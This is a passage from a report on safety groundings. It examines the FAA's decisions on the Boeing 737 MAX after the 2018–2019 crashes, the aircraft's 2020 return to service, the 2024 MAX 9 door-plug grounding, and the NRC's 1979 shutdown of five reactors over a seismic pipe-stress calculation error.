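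Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, disclosed the estimate at a hearing in December 2019 and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX when it had the result. He said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents, Marco News reported. Dickson answered that no number of accidents was acceptable and that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. The second claim was misleading, because Dickson later wrote that the FAA had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. When the FAA issued the directive, it had already decided that the permanent fix had to be a design change.

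A better explanation is that the FAA thought the directive would keep the aircraft safe enough until that change was ready. Dickson defended the decision on these grounds, according to the engineering magazine Aerospace America. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and only a few hundred of the 4,800 aircraft would be flying before then.

A rough calculation shows why waiting could have looked reasonable. If 4,800 aircraft each made five flights a day for 30 years, they would make about 263 million flights, so 15.4 accidents would mean one in every 17 million. The fleet of the time might have made around 420,000 flights between early December and July. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another such crash before the fix was therefore only about one in 40, so the prospect of 15 crashes over several decades did not by itself prove that the aircraft had to stop at once. But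 this argument depended on the guess that 99 crews in 100 would save the aircraft, and the FAA had little evidence for it.

FAA engineers presented the estimate to a review board in Seattle on 11 December. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, later told committee staff that he was not familiar with the estimate's details. The FAA refused to tell the committee which senior officials had known about it.

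### The winter without a fix

Boeing had not delivered new software by the end of its six weeks. In a presentation to the FAA on 17 December about how it had developed MCAS, the company acknowledged several gaps in its work. Its engineers had identified a false reading from one sensor as a possible failure but left it out of their analysis of single and multiple failures. They also had not repeated that analysis after giving MCAS more power during flight testing. Boeing nonetheless concluded that it had broken no rules, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in a draft review dated 8 February.

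The FAA now wanted a training proposal for the revised MCAS. On 30 January Boeing proposed the lowest level of training, which required pilots only to read written material. It maintained that the differences MCAS made between the MAX and the previous 737 did not affect flight safety. On 1 March the FAA expressed doubt that this would be enough but agreed to test the proposal in simulators on 13 March, which became the day of the grounding.

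Bahrami briefed DeFazio and the chairman of the aviation subcommittee on 14 February, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off". Meanwhile, Ed Pierson, a recently retired Boeing manager, was warning the company about exhausted workers and poor quality control at the MAX factory. In 2018 he had recommended stopping the production line. On 19 February he asked Boeing's directors to pass his concerns to the FAA and the crash investigators, but he received no reply. The committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash.

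Between the two crashes Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. All of them had the original version of MCAS.

### From the second crash to the US grounding

Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on Sunday 10 March in clear weather. As in the Lion Air crash, the aircraft was almost new, it got into difficulty soon after take-off, and everyone on board died.

China was the first country to ground the MAX, on Monday 11 March. The same day, the FAA sent other countries a notice that the aircraft remained airworthy. The FAA acknowledged the reports of similarities with the Lion Air crash but said it had no data on which to "draw any conclusions or take any actions". According to the notice, 59 airlines flew the MAX worldwide. US airlines had 74 of the 387 aircraft.

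By Tuesday, regulators in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had joined China. Airlines in Brazil, India, Norway, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey had also stopped flying the aircraft. At 6:10 that evening, acting FAA Administrator Daniel Elwell said the FAA's review of data from airlines and pilots "shows no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for grounding the aircraft. He said no foreign regulator had supplied data that would justify doing so.

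On Wednesday 13 March, Canada grounded the MAX after examining new satellite tracking of the Ethiopian aircraft, which showed investigators the flight's path before they had read its data recorder. According to *Pilots offer insights on Boeing 737 crashes*, an article from the private pilots' association AOPA, officials said the path showed the crew trying to stop a descent, as the Lion Air crew had done. Canada's minister did not claim a common cause, and WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* described the similarities as "possible but unproven".

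Boeing called the FAA that morning with its own evidence. Bahrami told House committee staff that the company overlaid the tracks of the two flights and pointed out how similar they were. It also reported that investigators had found a flap actuator, the device that moves a wing flap, in the retracted position. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so it could have been active. The wreckage did not prove that it had been, because airliners routinely retract their flaps soon after take-off. Bahrami recalled that Boeing asked what he was going to do. He went to Elwell's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet.

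President Donald Trump announced the grounding that afternoon. *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) presented it as the president reversing the FAA's position. Legally, however, the order was Elwell's. Bahrami also said that the agency made its decision before the announcement, though he had an obvious interest in showing that the FAA had followed the evidence. AIN (2019) reported that the FAA was by then the last authority in the world still allowing the MAX to fly.

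Boeing had also changed its position by Wednesday. According to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*, it still expressed confidence in the aircraft but recommended suspending the whole world fleet "out of an abundance of caution" and to reassure the public. The FAA was therefore not acting against Boeing's wishes. Southwest had 34 of the aircraft, American had 24 and United had 14, according to GeekWire, a Seattle news site. Unlike many foreign airlines, these three kept flying them until the order. In November, airlines had asked Boeing to explain MCAS.

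In the order, the FAA found only "some similarities" between the two crashes that warranted investigating whether they had the same cause. Airlines that disobeyed could lose their operating certificates. The FAA could permit flights without passengers, for example to move an aircraft to storage or test a repair. Otherwise the grounding would last until the Administrator decided that it was no longer necessary, and the order did not specify what Boeing had to do first.

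### Whether the FAA already had enough data

The FAA's case for waiting was that regulators should act on evidence about the aircraft. On Monday and Tuesday it knew that a second MAX had crashed soon after take-off, but not why. A bomb, a bird strike or a maintenance error could have brought it down. Dickson called the FAA a "data-driven, risk-based decision-making oversight organization" in his statement to the U.S. House of Representatives that December. Canada had also waited for the satellite data, so this thinking was not purely American.

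The FAA's critics replied that two similar crashes of a new type within five months were data enough. The accident rate gives a way to test this claim. The number of flights can be estimated from the size of the fleet, which grew from nothing in May 2017 to about 240 aircraft at the time of the Lion Air crash and 387 by the second. Assuming steady deliveries and five flights a day for each aircraft, the figures are approximately as follows:

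| Period | Average fleet | Days | Flights | Fatal crashes | Crashes per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 to the Lion Air crash | 120 | 525 | 315,000 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Lion Air crash to the Ethiopian crash | 310 | 132 | 205,000 | 1 | 4.9 |
| Whole period | | | 520,000 | 2 | 3.8 |

At four flights a day, the overall rate would be nearly five fatal crashes per million flights, and at six, a little over three. Either would be terrible for a modern airliner. If the true rate had been one fatal crash per five million flights, roughly normal for large jets at the time, the chance of two or more crashes in 520,000 flights would have been about one in 200. Even at one per million, the chance would have been about one in 10.

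The crash rate alone was uncertain evidence, because two crashes are a small sample and ending the count on the day of a crash makes the rate look somewhat worse. Regulators also watch many types of aircraft, so one of them will occasionally have a run of crashes by chance. But the FAA had also known since November of a defect that could make the MAX dive soon after take-off, and it had told pilots how to prevent that. When another MAX crashed soon after take-off on Sunday, one of the most likely explanations was that the precaution the FAA was relying on had failed. That gave the FAA a strong reason to stop flights that day while investigators found the cause.

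Elwell's point about the absence of "systemic performance issues" was weaker than it sounded. If the data came mainly from US airlines, they covered about a fifth of the fleet and perhaps 100,000 flights. Even at 3.8 crashes per million flights, US airlines would have had about a two-in-three chance of having no crash. Reports of sensor faults or unexpected trim movements might have revealed the problem sooner, but a clean record over so few flights could not show that the MAX was safe.

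The second crash also discredited the December estimate. The FAA's assumptions implied one MCAS crash in about 17 million flights, but the Ethiopian aircraft crashed after the fleet had made only about 200,000 flights since the Lion Air crash. If the assumptions had been correct, the chance of another crash that soon would have been little more than 1 percent.

No other MAX crashed between 10 and 13 March, so no one died because of the three-day delay. The MAX should have been grounded after the Lion Air crash, but it was allowed to keep flying on an untested assumption about pilots.

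## How the 737 MAX was allowed to fly again, 2019–2020

The FAA lifted its grounding of the 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 616 days, compared with 37 days for the DC-10. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, called the MAX grounding the longest of a jetliner in US history.

Few people expected that in March 2019. Since the first crash, Boeing had been working on new software for MCAS, the system that pushed the nose down in both accidents. Two days before the grounding, the FAA still planned to make that software mandatory by April.

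The physical work was minor. The cost estimates in the FAA's return directive add up to at most $11,610 in labour and parts per aircraft, mostly for moving some wires. The long delay came from finding out what else was wrong and proving that the changes worked.

### Why a software fix took 20 months

Boeing's first redesign addressed only what activated MCAS and what let it activate repeatedly. Continued testing led the FAA to examine the whole speed trim system, the automatic stabilizer control that includes MCAS (FAA, 2020). This wider review found two hazards that had played no part in either crash.

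One problem was that a fault in a single chip in the flight control computers could send false commands to the stabilizer. The aircraft's survival would then depend on how fast the pilots reacted. Boeing and the FAA considered this failure extremely remote, but the FAA had already relied on quick reactions in November 2018 and would not do so again. Boeing had to submit a new design in which the aircraft's two computers ran simultaneously and checked each other. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), initial testing of this design ended in November 2019 and the final evaluation ended in August 2020.

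Boeing found the other hazard in the wiring. Some of the stabilizer's wires ran closer together than the FAA's rules allowed, so a short circuit could have moved the stabilizer without any command. The computer problem became public in June 2019 and the wiring problem around the end of that year. If the FAA had approved the software in April 2019 as planned, the MAX would have returned to service with both problems.

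Boeing kept forecasting that the 737 MAX would return sooner than it did. In July 2019 it prepared its accounts on the assumption that approval would come early in the fourth quarter. In November it expected to resume deliveries in December, and in January 2020 it moved the date to the middle of that year. The forecasts were expensive because Boeing kept building about 42 aircraft a month that it could not deliver, and it stopped the production line only in January 2020. Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020) put the stock of undelivered aircraft at 450, more than the fleet in service at the time of the grounding.

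Stephen Dickson, who became FAA Administrator in August 2019, publicly refused to follow Boeing's timeline. In November he told his staff to take whatever time they needed. In December he met Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and the FAA told Congress that the company's schedule was unrealistic. Boeing dismissed Muilenburg later that month.

The certification flights began in the last week of June 2020, and the FAA took more than four months after them to approve the design. It published a draft directive in August and received about 230 submissions in response. Pilots and regulators from four jurisdictions tried out the new procedures in September. Boeing did not submit its final design documents until 16 October, and the FAA gave its approval a month later.

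### What the Joint Authorities Technical Review found

The FAA also had to find out how it had approved the original MCAS. In June 2019 it set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel led by Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia, Canada and the European Union. The panel delivered its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), on 11 October.

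The panel's central finding, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), was that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and had too limited a role in overseeing the work, to assess Boeing's proposals properly. Insurance Journal (2019) quoted the panel as saying there had been "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the new design. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the panel also found that Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots.

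The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and the panel also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on them. A regulator that relies on such employees may not learn that anything is wrong until an aircraft crashes. During the redesign, the FAA therefore itself decided whether the new MCAS complied with FAA rules, and delegated none of those decisions.

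The panel reviewed the original certification and made 12 recommendations. The FAA says it addressed all those that applied to the MAX before the aircraft returned to service. A separate Technical Advisory Board, with members from NASA, the Air Force, a Transportation Department research centre and the FAA, examined the new software. Its FAA members had not worked on the original certification. The FAA resolved every issue that the board said had to be settled before the MAX flew again.

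### The return conditions and the evidence for them

The FAA's directive of 18 November set the conditions for the 72 existing aircraft on the US register. It did not cover two other important conditions, on pilot training and the inspection of new aircraft.

The first change required MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and warns the crew. Boeing and the FAA tested the software with various sensor faults, including an oscillating reading and a pair of readings whose difference stayed just within the 5.5-degree limit.

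The British Airline Pilots Association and the families of those killed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 wanted a third sensor because, they argued, a computer with only two cannot tell which one is wrong. The FAA replied that the computer did not need to, because the aircraft can fly and land safely with MCAS off. Its answer depended on this being true, so it required tests of how the MAX behaved near a stall with MCAS on and off.

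MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Releasing the trim switches no longer resets it, and it can activate again only after the angle has fallen back to a low value. The FAA required that the crew be able to survive a single mistaken activation, and it confirmed this through analysis and testing.

The directive also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can always control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone. The FAA required evidence that pilots could turn the stabilizer by hand with the electric trim off, because the Ethiopian crew had met very high forces on the manual wheel. Testers measured the strength of men and women of different builds. The FAA then flew the aircraft with the stabilizer further out of position than any failure of the new software could put it, at speeds up to the operating limit.

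The standard behind these changes was that safe flight after a foreseeable stabilizer failure should not depend on how quickly a pilot carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing asked the FAA to clarify this wording, arguing that every emergency calls for some promptness, but the FAA kept it.

For the cross-check between the two computers, Boeing had to show in simulators and in flight that the aircraft stayed controllable after a single chip failed. The FAA audited the software's development in June and September 2020 to verify that the code met its safety requirements.

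For the wiring change, Boeing had to produce a safety analysis showing that the separated wires complied with FAA rules, and mechanics then had to spend up to 79 hours on each aircraft. One commenter objected that the wires had nothing to do with repeated nose-down commands, but the FAA required the change because the existing wiring broke its rules.

The FAA did not take as broad an approach to crew alerts. The air traffic controllers' union, whose members include FAA engineers, wanted the cockpit changes to meet the current rules on these alerts, but the MAX was exempt from parts of those rules. The FAA refused and held the aircraft to the standards it had applied when it first certified the MAX. This is a weak part of the decision, since confusing alarms had made both emergencies harder to understand. The FAA did require new display software so that the alert for disagreeing sensors worked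 on every aircraft, as Boeing had originally intended.

Airlines also had to put eight new or revised emergency procedures into the flight manual. Crews with varying experience tried the procedures and the accompanying training in September at London's Gatwick Airport. The regulators concluded from these trials that written material was not enough and that pilots needed time in a full flight simulator. The directive did not require the simulator sessions, but the FAA separately made airlines add them to their training programmes.

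Each existing aircraft then had to pass two checks. Mechanics tested both angle-of-attack sensors, because a repair shop had miscalibrated a sensor on the Lion Air aircraft and nobody had noticed. The aircraft also had to make a basic check flight without passengers, reaching 20,000 feet with the flaps up, but the FAA specified no manoeuvres.

FAA staff individually inspected only the aircraft built since the grounding, which still lacked their first airworthiness certificates. Boeing employees had previously issued these certificates on the FAA's behalf, but the agency now kept that power and promised to review each aircraft in person. Hundreds of aircraft were in storage, so this covered much of the fleet about to enter service.

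Boeing still produced most of the data. The FAA says more than 40 of its staff worked full-time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. Yet it ran only about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests, and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. The crash victims' families asked to see the full safety analysis, but the FAA refused, citing trade secrets law and arguing that manufacturers would share less with it if it published their data. Foreign regulators did receive the data, so they could check the FAA's conclusions much better than the families could.

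### What regulators abroad added

After a crash, other countries have usually followed the regulator that certified the design, but this time several did not. Within days of the grounding, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set four conditions for letting the 737 MAX fly again, according to Wings Magazine. EASA had to understand both accidents sufficiently, approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory, finish its own extended design review, and ensure that crews were adequately trained.

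About 20 EASA experts worked on the case for some 20 months, according to EASA (2020). Its director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had carried out its own flight tests and "did not rely on others to do this for us" (AirlineRatings, *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*). EASA and Canada's regulator allowed pilots to silence the stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker, as pilots' unions had asked, because a faulty sensor can set it off and keep it going for the whole flight. The FAA disagreed because it thought some pilots could not easily reach the breaker and might pull the wrong one.

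| Regulator | Grounded | Cleared to return | Main difference from the FAA's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | |
| Transport Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | Pilots may silence a false stick shaker |
| EASA | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | The same, plus a ban on some high-precision approaches |
| Civil Aviation Administration of China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Clear conclusions from both accident investigations |

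EASA also got Boeing to promise to develop a further safeguard for the angle-of-attack readings. In December 2022 Congress required airlines to add such a safeguard, and a way to silence false stall warnings, to MAX aircraft already in service. The FAA had judged both unnecessary for the aircraft's return. This shows that independent review produced improvements the FAA would not have required, though it does not prove that the MAX was unsafe in 2020.

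China's delay is harder to interpret. Its first passenger flight with the MAX came only in January 2023, long after regulators who had seen the same data had cleared the plane. China had asked for design approval, retraining and clear accident findings, but its relations with the United States were also poor, so safety concerns alone may not explain the delay.

The regulators also set rules for foreign airlines' aircraft. EASA (2021) required foreign airlines' pilots to complete the simulator training before flying a MAX commercially in Europe. The FAA immediately lifted its ban on foreign-registered aircraft, but said it would restrict those whose home regulator did not require the new design or something equally safe. It relied on the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates that meet minimum standards. The FAA's approach was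 more cautious than the 1979 ban on all foreign DC-10s, which a court later found unlawful.

### The cost to Boeing and the law of 2020

In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost about $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines, $6.3 billion in higher costs for building the aircraft, and about $4 billion for the production shutdown and slow restart. The estimate assumed the aircraft would return to service in mid-2020 and left out cancelled orders. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to a settlement of more than $2.5 billion with the Justice Department, but $1.77 billion of that was also compensation for airlines, so adding the two totals would count some money twice.

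Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and the Act forbids managers to interfere with those employees. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before delegating decisions on a critical design feature to the manufacturer.

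These provisions dealt with the certification failures the joint review had found. The Act did much less about the FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash. It ordered an outside study of the method behind the estimate of 15 more crashes, but it did not set a level of risk at which the FAA must ground an aircraft.

### The MAX 9 grounding of January 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. All 177 people on board survived. Alaska stopped flying its 65 MAX 9s that night, and the next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same type of plug.

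The FAA acted within a day, without knowing why the door plug had come off. Its emergency directive required an inspection before further flight, which the agency expected to take four to eight hours per aircraft. The grounding lasted longer because the FAA rejected Boeing's first inspection instructions. It demanded results from 40 aircraft before approving a method. Alaska and United, the two US airlines with the model, reported loose hardware on some of their other aircraft.

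On 24 January the FAA approved the final instructions. Mechanics had to examine the bolts, guide tracks and fittings of both door plugs, tighten the fasteners and repair any damage. Alaska resumed flights on 26 January, 20 days after the order, and United followed the next day.

The halt could end so quickly because a mechanic could see whether a plug's bolts were missing, and each aircraft that passed could fly without waiting for the rest. The 40 trial inspections were still a sensible precaution, because inspectors in 1979 had cleared two DC-10s with cracked pylons. In 2019, every MAX had the same faulty software, so inspecting individual aircraft would have achieved nothing. The FAA needed a new design and evidence of how software and crews would cope with failures that had not yet happened.

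The NTSB reported on 6 February that four bolts meant to hold the plug appeared to have been missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. Workers there had opened the plug to repair rivets. Fleet inspections could not fix how Boeing built aircraft, so the FAA dealt with production separately. On the day it approved the inspections, it barred Boeing from increasing MAX production and held the company to 38 aircraft a month until October 2025.

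## Five reactors shut in 1979 over a calculation error

On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered the owners of five reactors to shut them down within 48 hours and keep them shut. The reactors were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee in Maine, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. Five days earlier, the NRC had learned that Stone & Webster, the engineering firm that designed the plants, had used a computer program that could understate the strain an earthquake would put on pipes in their safety systems. No pipe had failed at these plants, whereas every aircraft grounding described so far followed an accident.

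The orders probably stopped only three running reactors. Surry 2 was already shut for repairs to its steam generators, and Beaver Valley's owner had taken its reactor off power on 9 March.

### How opposite loads cancelled

An earthquake shakes the ground horizontally and vertically at once. Either kind of shaking can push a pipe with bends both sideways and up or down. An engineer checking the vertical load at one point therefore has to combine two figures, one from the horizontal shaking and one from the vertical.

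Stone & Webster's program, PIPESTRESS, calculated these loads separately and then added them with their plus and minus signs, so that loads in opposite directions cancelled. In an invented example, horizontal shaking produces a peak load of +60 units on a pipe support and vertical shaking produces −50. The total depends on how the engineer combines them:

| Method | Calculation | Combined load |
|---|---|---|
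| Signed addition | 60 − 50 | 10 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | √(60² + 50²) | about 78 |
| Absolute addition | 60 + 50 | 110 |

Signed addition fails because each figure is a peak, the largest load at any moment of the earthquake. The pipe swings back and forth, so a load that reaches 60 in one direction soon pushes in the other. The two loads also usually peak at different moments. An engineer who knows only the peaks cannot assume that the loads will offset each other.

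Absolute addition assumes the worst case, in which both loads peak together and in the same direction. The square root of the sum of squares treats the two loads as independent, and so unlikely to peak together, and gives a figure in between. The NRC accepted either method, but allowed signed addition only in a much more complex analysis that follows the loads from moment to moment.

The program did not understate every load. If both loads in the example had been positive, it would have given 110, the same as the most cautious method. Estimates of the typical error vary widely. Jack Devanney, a critic of the NRC, says the program calculated earthquake loads at a sixth to a third of their correct values. The consultancy Arthur D. Little, whose own program also used signed addition, told the NRC that loads could cancel completely within one pattern of vibration. Because a pipe vibrates in several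 patterns at once, however, the firm expected the combined result to be off by only about a third.

At a public meeting in June, transcribed in the NRC's *Briefing on Seismic Design Capability of Operating Reactors* (1979), Commissioner Victor Gilinsky called signed addition "dead wrong" and asked how so many expert firms had come to use it. Larry Shao of the NRC's staff replied that this kind of earthquake analysis was new when the plants were designed, and that the NRC had taken no position on the method before 1972. The NRC published detailed guidance in December 1974 but did not check which older plants had used methods it now considered unacceptable.

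The Reactor Safety Study, a government assessment of accident risks that used Surry as one of its model plants, was another chance to catch the error. According to the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*, the study's reviewers noticed that the way of combining loads was "not correct". But they thought the program used absolute values and concluded that the mistake made the design safer.

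### From a heavy valve to five orders

In 1978 Stone & Webster was planning a change to Beaver Valley's safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor in an emergency, and learned that some of its valves were heavier than the manufacturer's drawings showed. Its engineers recalculated the stresses with a newer program, NUPIPE, and some came out higher than in the original analysis. Duquesne Light, the plant's owner, reported the problem to the NRC on 26 October.

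The company's explanation kept changing. It first blamed hand calculations. On 9 November it withdrew that report because a computer analysis had in fact found the pipes acceptable. On 6 December it told the NRC that it had satisfactorily completed the necessary repairs. In this third report, the company mentioned that the two programs combined forces differently but maintained that the older method was acceptable for a plant of Beaver Valley's age.

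Within days of the first report, an NRC inspector asked what assurance there was that the error affected only six points on the pipes, only one safety system and only Beaver Valley. Inspectors got no answers when they returned to the site in mid-November, and further calls followed on four days between 30 November and 5 December. By 22 December the inspector and headquarters staff agreed that there might be a real problem.

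The NRC also lost time. Its regional office mailed a memorandum to headquarters on 18 January, but two weeks later nobody had formally passed the matter to the office that regulated operating reactors. On 1 March the staff asked for a sample computer run. Stone & Webster would not send one because it considered the data proprietary, but it agreed to bring one to a meeting on 8 March. The NRC's engineers arrived believing that both programs were sound and that someone had modelled the pipes wrongly or entered the wrong data, but they saw the signed addition when they looked at the run.

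The NRC then sent staff to Stone & Webster's Boston offices, where the firm devoted its computer entirely to recalculating the stresses. By 11 March the early results showed problems in Beaver Valley's pipes as well as their supports, and the next day the NRC's staff in Boston confirmed that some stresses exceeded the allowable limits. Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, proposed the shutdowns on 13 March, and the commissioners agreed.

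In a June letter to Congressman John Dingell, the NRC (1979) said it was "troubled by the length of time" the discovery had taken. Its inspectors had looked into whether anyone had broken the rule on reporting defects. The complaint was reasonable, but the NRC shared the blame, because 76 of the 133 days between Duquesne's first report and the March meeting came after its own staff had recognised a possible problem.

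When the NRC issued the orders, it had recalculated stresses for only part of one plant, but it knew that Stone & Webster had used the same program at the other four. In the Surry orders, Denton (1979) found a "potential for serious adverse effects" in an earthquake and said these effects "could be sufficiently widespread" to compromise the backup safety systems. The NRC told other reactor owners that it was "prudent to assume" the same of all five plants until someone had reanalysed their pipes.

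The fear was that one earthquake could break a pipe carrying the reactor's cooling water and also disable the emergency system meant to replace that water. Several backup systems protect a reactor well if they fail independently, but much less well if the same design error has weakened them all and the same earthquake shakes them.

Denton's orders took effect immediately. According to the times the owners gave the NRC, all five reactors would be below 200°F by 10:40 p.m. on 15 March. The orders also set clear conditions for restarting. The owners had to reanalyse every affected safety system with a program free of the error and then correct anything that did not meet the engineering code for pipes.

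### What the reanalysis found

| Reactor | Before the order | Where designers had used signed addition | NRC permission to operate | Replacement power, net cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | Running | 19 pipe lines | 24 May | $450,000, oil |
| FitzPatrick | Running | Extensively | 14 August | $330,000, oil |
| Beaver Valley 1 | Off power since 9 March | Extensively | August | $160,000, mainly coal |
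| Surry 1 | Running | Extensively | 22 August | $340,000, oil |
| Surry 2 | Shut for repairs | Extensively | Still under repair in October | None counted |

The NRC checked the new calculations independently. It gave the owners and their contractors a set of test problems, which Brookhaven National Laboratory also solved. Brookhaven then redid the calculations for a sample of real piping from each affected plant, and NRC staff read parts of the programs' code.

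Maine Yankee restarted first because the error turned out to be less widespread there than the NRC had thought. At Surry 1, engineers had analysed 69 sections of piping by late June and found only one that needed a repair because of signed addition. By that summer, the results at Beaver Valley had required three additional shock absorbers, at least one stronger pipe joint and changes to six pipe supports.

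These small numbers probably understate the effect of the error, because the reanalysis also changed other assumptions. At Beaver Valley and Surry, which stand on soil, the engineers replaced an overly cautious model of building motion with a more realistic one. Many other supports at Beaver Valley passed only after the engineers left out a load that the current engineering code no longer required. If they had corrected only the addition, more of the piping would have failed the test.

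Most of the excess stress arose instead because the plants did not match their drawings. NRC staff examined in detail nine sections of Surry 1's piping that needed repairs, and attributed the problems in seven to differences between the design and what the builders had installed. These differences delayed Surry 1's restart, which the staff had expected in early July. The NRC identified significant discrepancies at 11 operating reactors, including missing and misplaced supports. One pipe that should have run straight had a bend that shifted it six feet sideways over a 13-foot run.

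The NRC had shut the reactors over a different hidden defect, and the search for it uncovered these faults, which routine checks had missed. Inspectors found loose fasteners on DC-10s in the same way that summer. At the end of June the NRC prepared to require all owners of operating plants to compare their safety piping with the design.

The NRC later estimated that the newly discovered earthquake weaknesses made a core meltdown three to four times as likely as the Reactor Safety Study had calculated. The study had treated earthquakes as a minor part of the risk.

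### The dispute over cost

The shutdown came during an oil crisis. Strikers had closed most of Iran's oil fields the previous December. Production resumed only in March, at about half its former level, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Energy Crunch* (1979). The owners of three of the reactors could replace the lost power only by burning more oil.

Denton acknowledged that electricity would probably cost more. But the NRC held that it could not consider the economic and social effects of its safety decisions, according to *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), an Associated Press report in the Fort Myers News-Press. The courts had not yet settled whether it could. According to Devanney, NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie told a Senate hearing that the shutdown would cost consumers "an arm and a leg" and joked about "the shrieks from the Energy Department". The NRC also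 received letters praising the orders.

Devanney puts the extra oil demand at 180,000 barrels a day and the cost at $350 million or more. The NRC's figures for the individual plants add up to only about 75,000 barrels a day. Devanney seems to have assumed that oil replaced the full output of all five reactors, although Surry 2 was not running and Beaver Valley's owner relied mainly on coal. Multiplying the NRC's daily costs by the length of each shutdown gives a total of about $160 million. The actual cost may be somewhat higher, because oil prices rose during the year.

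Even $160 million was a lot to pay for protection against an unlikely event. Denton told Congress that the chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design allowed for was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at each site. The four reactors other than Surry 2 lost a combined year and a half or so of operation, so the chance of such an earthquake hitting one of them in that time was between about 1 in 700 and 1 in 7,000. Even if such an earthquake were certain to cause a meltdown, the shutdown would have paid for itself only if a meltdown cost at least $110 billion at the higher odds, or $1.1 trillion at the lower.

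The comparison is less favourable to the critics if weaker earthquakes could also do serious damage. The NRC estimated that about 5 percent of the stresses and loads at Beaver Valley might exceed their limits at well under half the ground acceleration the plant was meant to withstand. It expected shaking that strong once every few hundred years, or perhaps less often. If the interval were 300 years at every site, the break-even cost of a meltdown would fall to about $33 billion. But a pipe stressed beyond its allowable limit does not necessarily break. The NRC also warned that experts' estimates for the same site could differ by more than a factor of ten.

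The shutdown was easier to defend in March than in July. On 13 March Denton knew that some of Beaver Valley's pipes had failed the test, but not how many more would fail there or elsewhere. Shutting the reactors for a few weeks would help him find out. By late June the NRC had learned that signed addition accounted for very few of the repairs at Surry 1, while three of the reactors were still shut, costing their customers more than $800,000 a day.

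On 17 April a magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck about 10 kilometres from Maine Yankee, one of the plants shut down, and operators felt it in the control room. Time's *A long, arduous cooldown at Three Mile Island* remarked that the NRC had "guessed right". But the earthquake damaged nothing and was too weak to trigger the plant's recorder of strong ground motion, so it is little evidence that the shutdown was justified.

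Witnesses for Stone & Webster told congressional committees that the NRC had safe alternatives. Hendrie answered them in his letter to Dingell:

- **Running at lower power.** This would have left the temperature and pressure in the pipes unchanged, so an earthquake would have been just as likely to break them.
- **Keeping an earthquake watch.** Nobody could forecast earthquakes accurately, and a warning would not have made the pipes any stronger.
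- **Adding staff.** Operators could already shut a reactor down at the first tremor. More people might have helped after an accident, but the NRC could not readily establish how much.

These were good answers to weak proposals. Devanney suggests a better alternative of letting the plants run and strengthening the supports at their next planned outage. Hendrie did not address that option in his letter, although by then the NRC had let other plants keep running while their owners checked the pipes.

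### Why other plants stayed open

On 14 April, two and a half weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC asked every owner of a reactor in operation or under construction whether its designers had used signed addition. *Bulletin 79-07* (1979) gave owners of operating reactors 10 days to reply. Those who found that their designers had used it did not have to shut down, but they had to submit a schedule for reanalysing the pipes and estimate how well the plant could withstand an earthquake in the meantime.

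Designers had used the method at 25 operating reactors, including the original five. At 16 of the other 20, they had applied it to only a limited part of the piping. At the two Point Beach reactors, for example, it affected four cooling lines in a radioactive waste system, which operators could isolate and did not need for a safe shutdown. At these 16, an earthquake was much less likely to both cause an accident and disable the emergency systems, which was a sound reason to let the reactors run.

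Designers had used signed addition extensively for the other four reactors. Brunswick 1 and 2 shut down voluntarily and restarted after the NRC reviewed them. Salem 1 was shut in June, and the NRC intended to settle the matter before the reactor restarted. The NRC let Indian Point 3 keep operating after examining how its designers had used the method and what safety margins remained.

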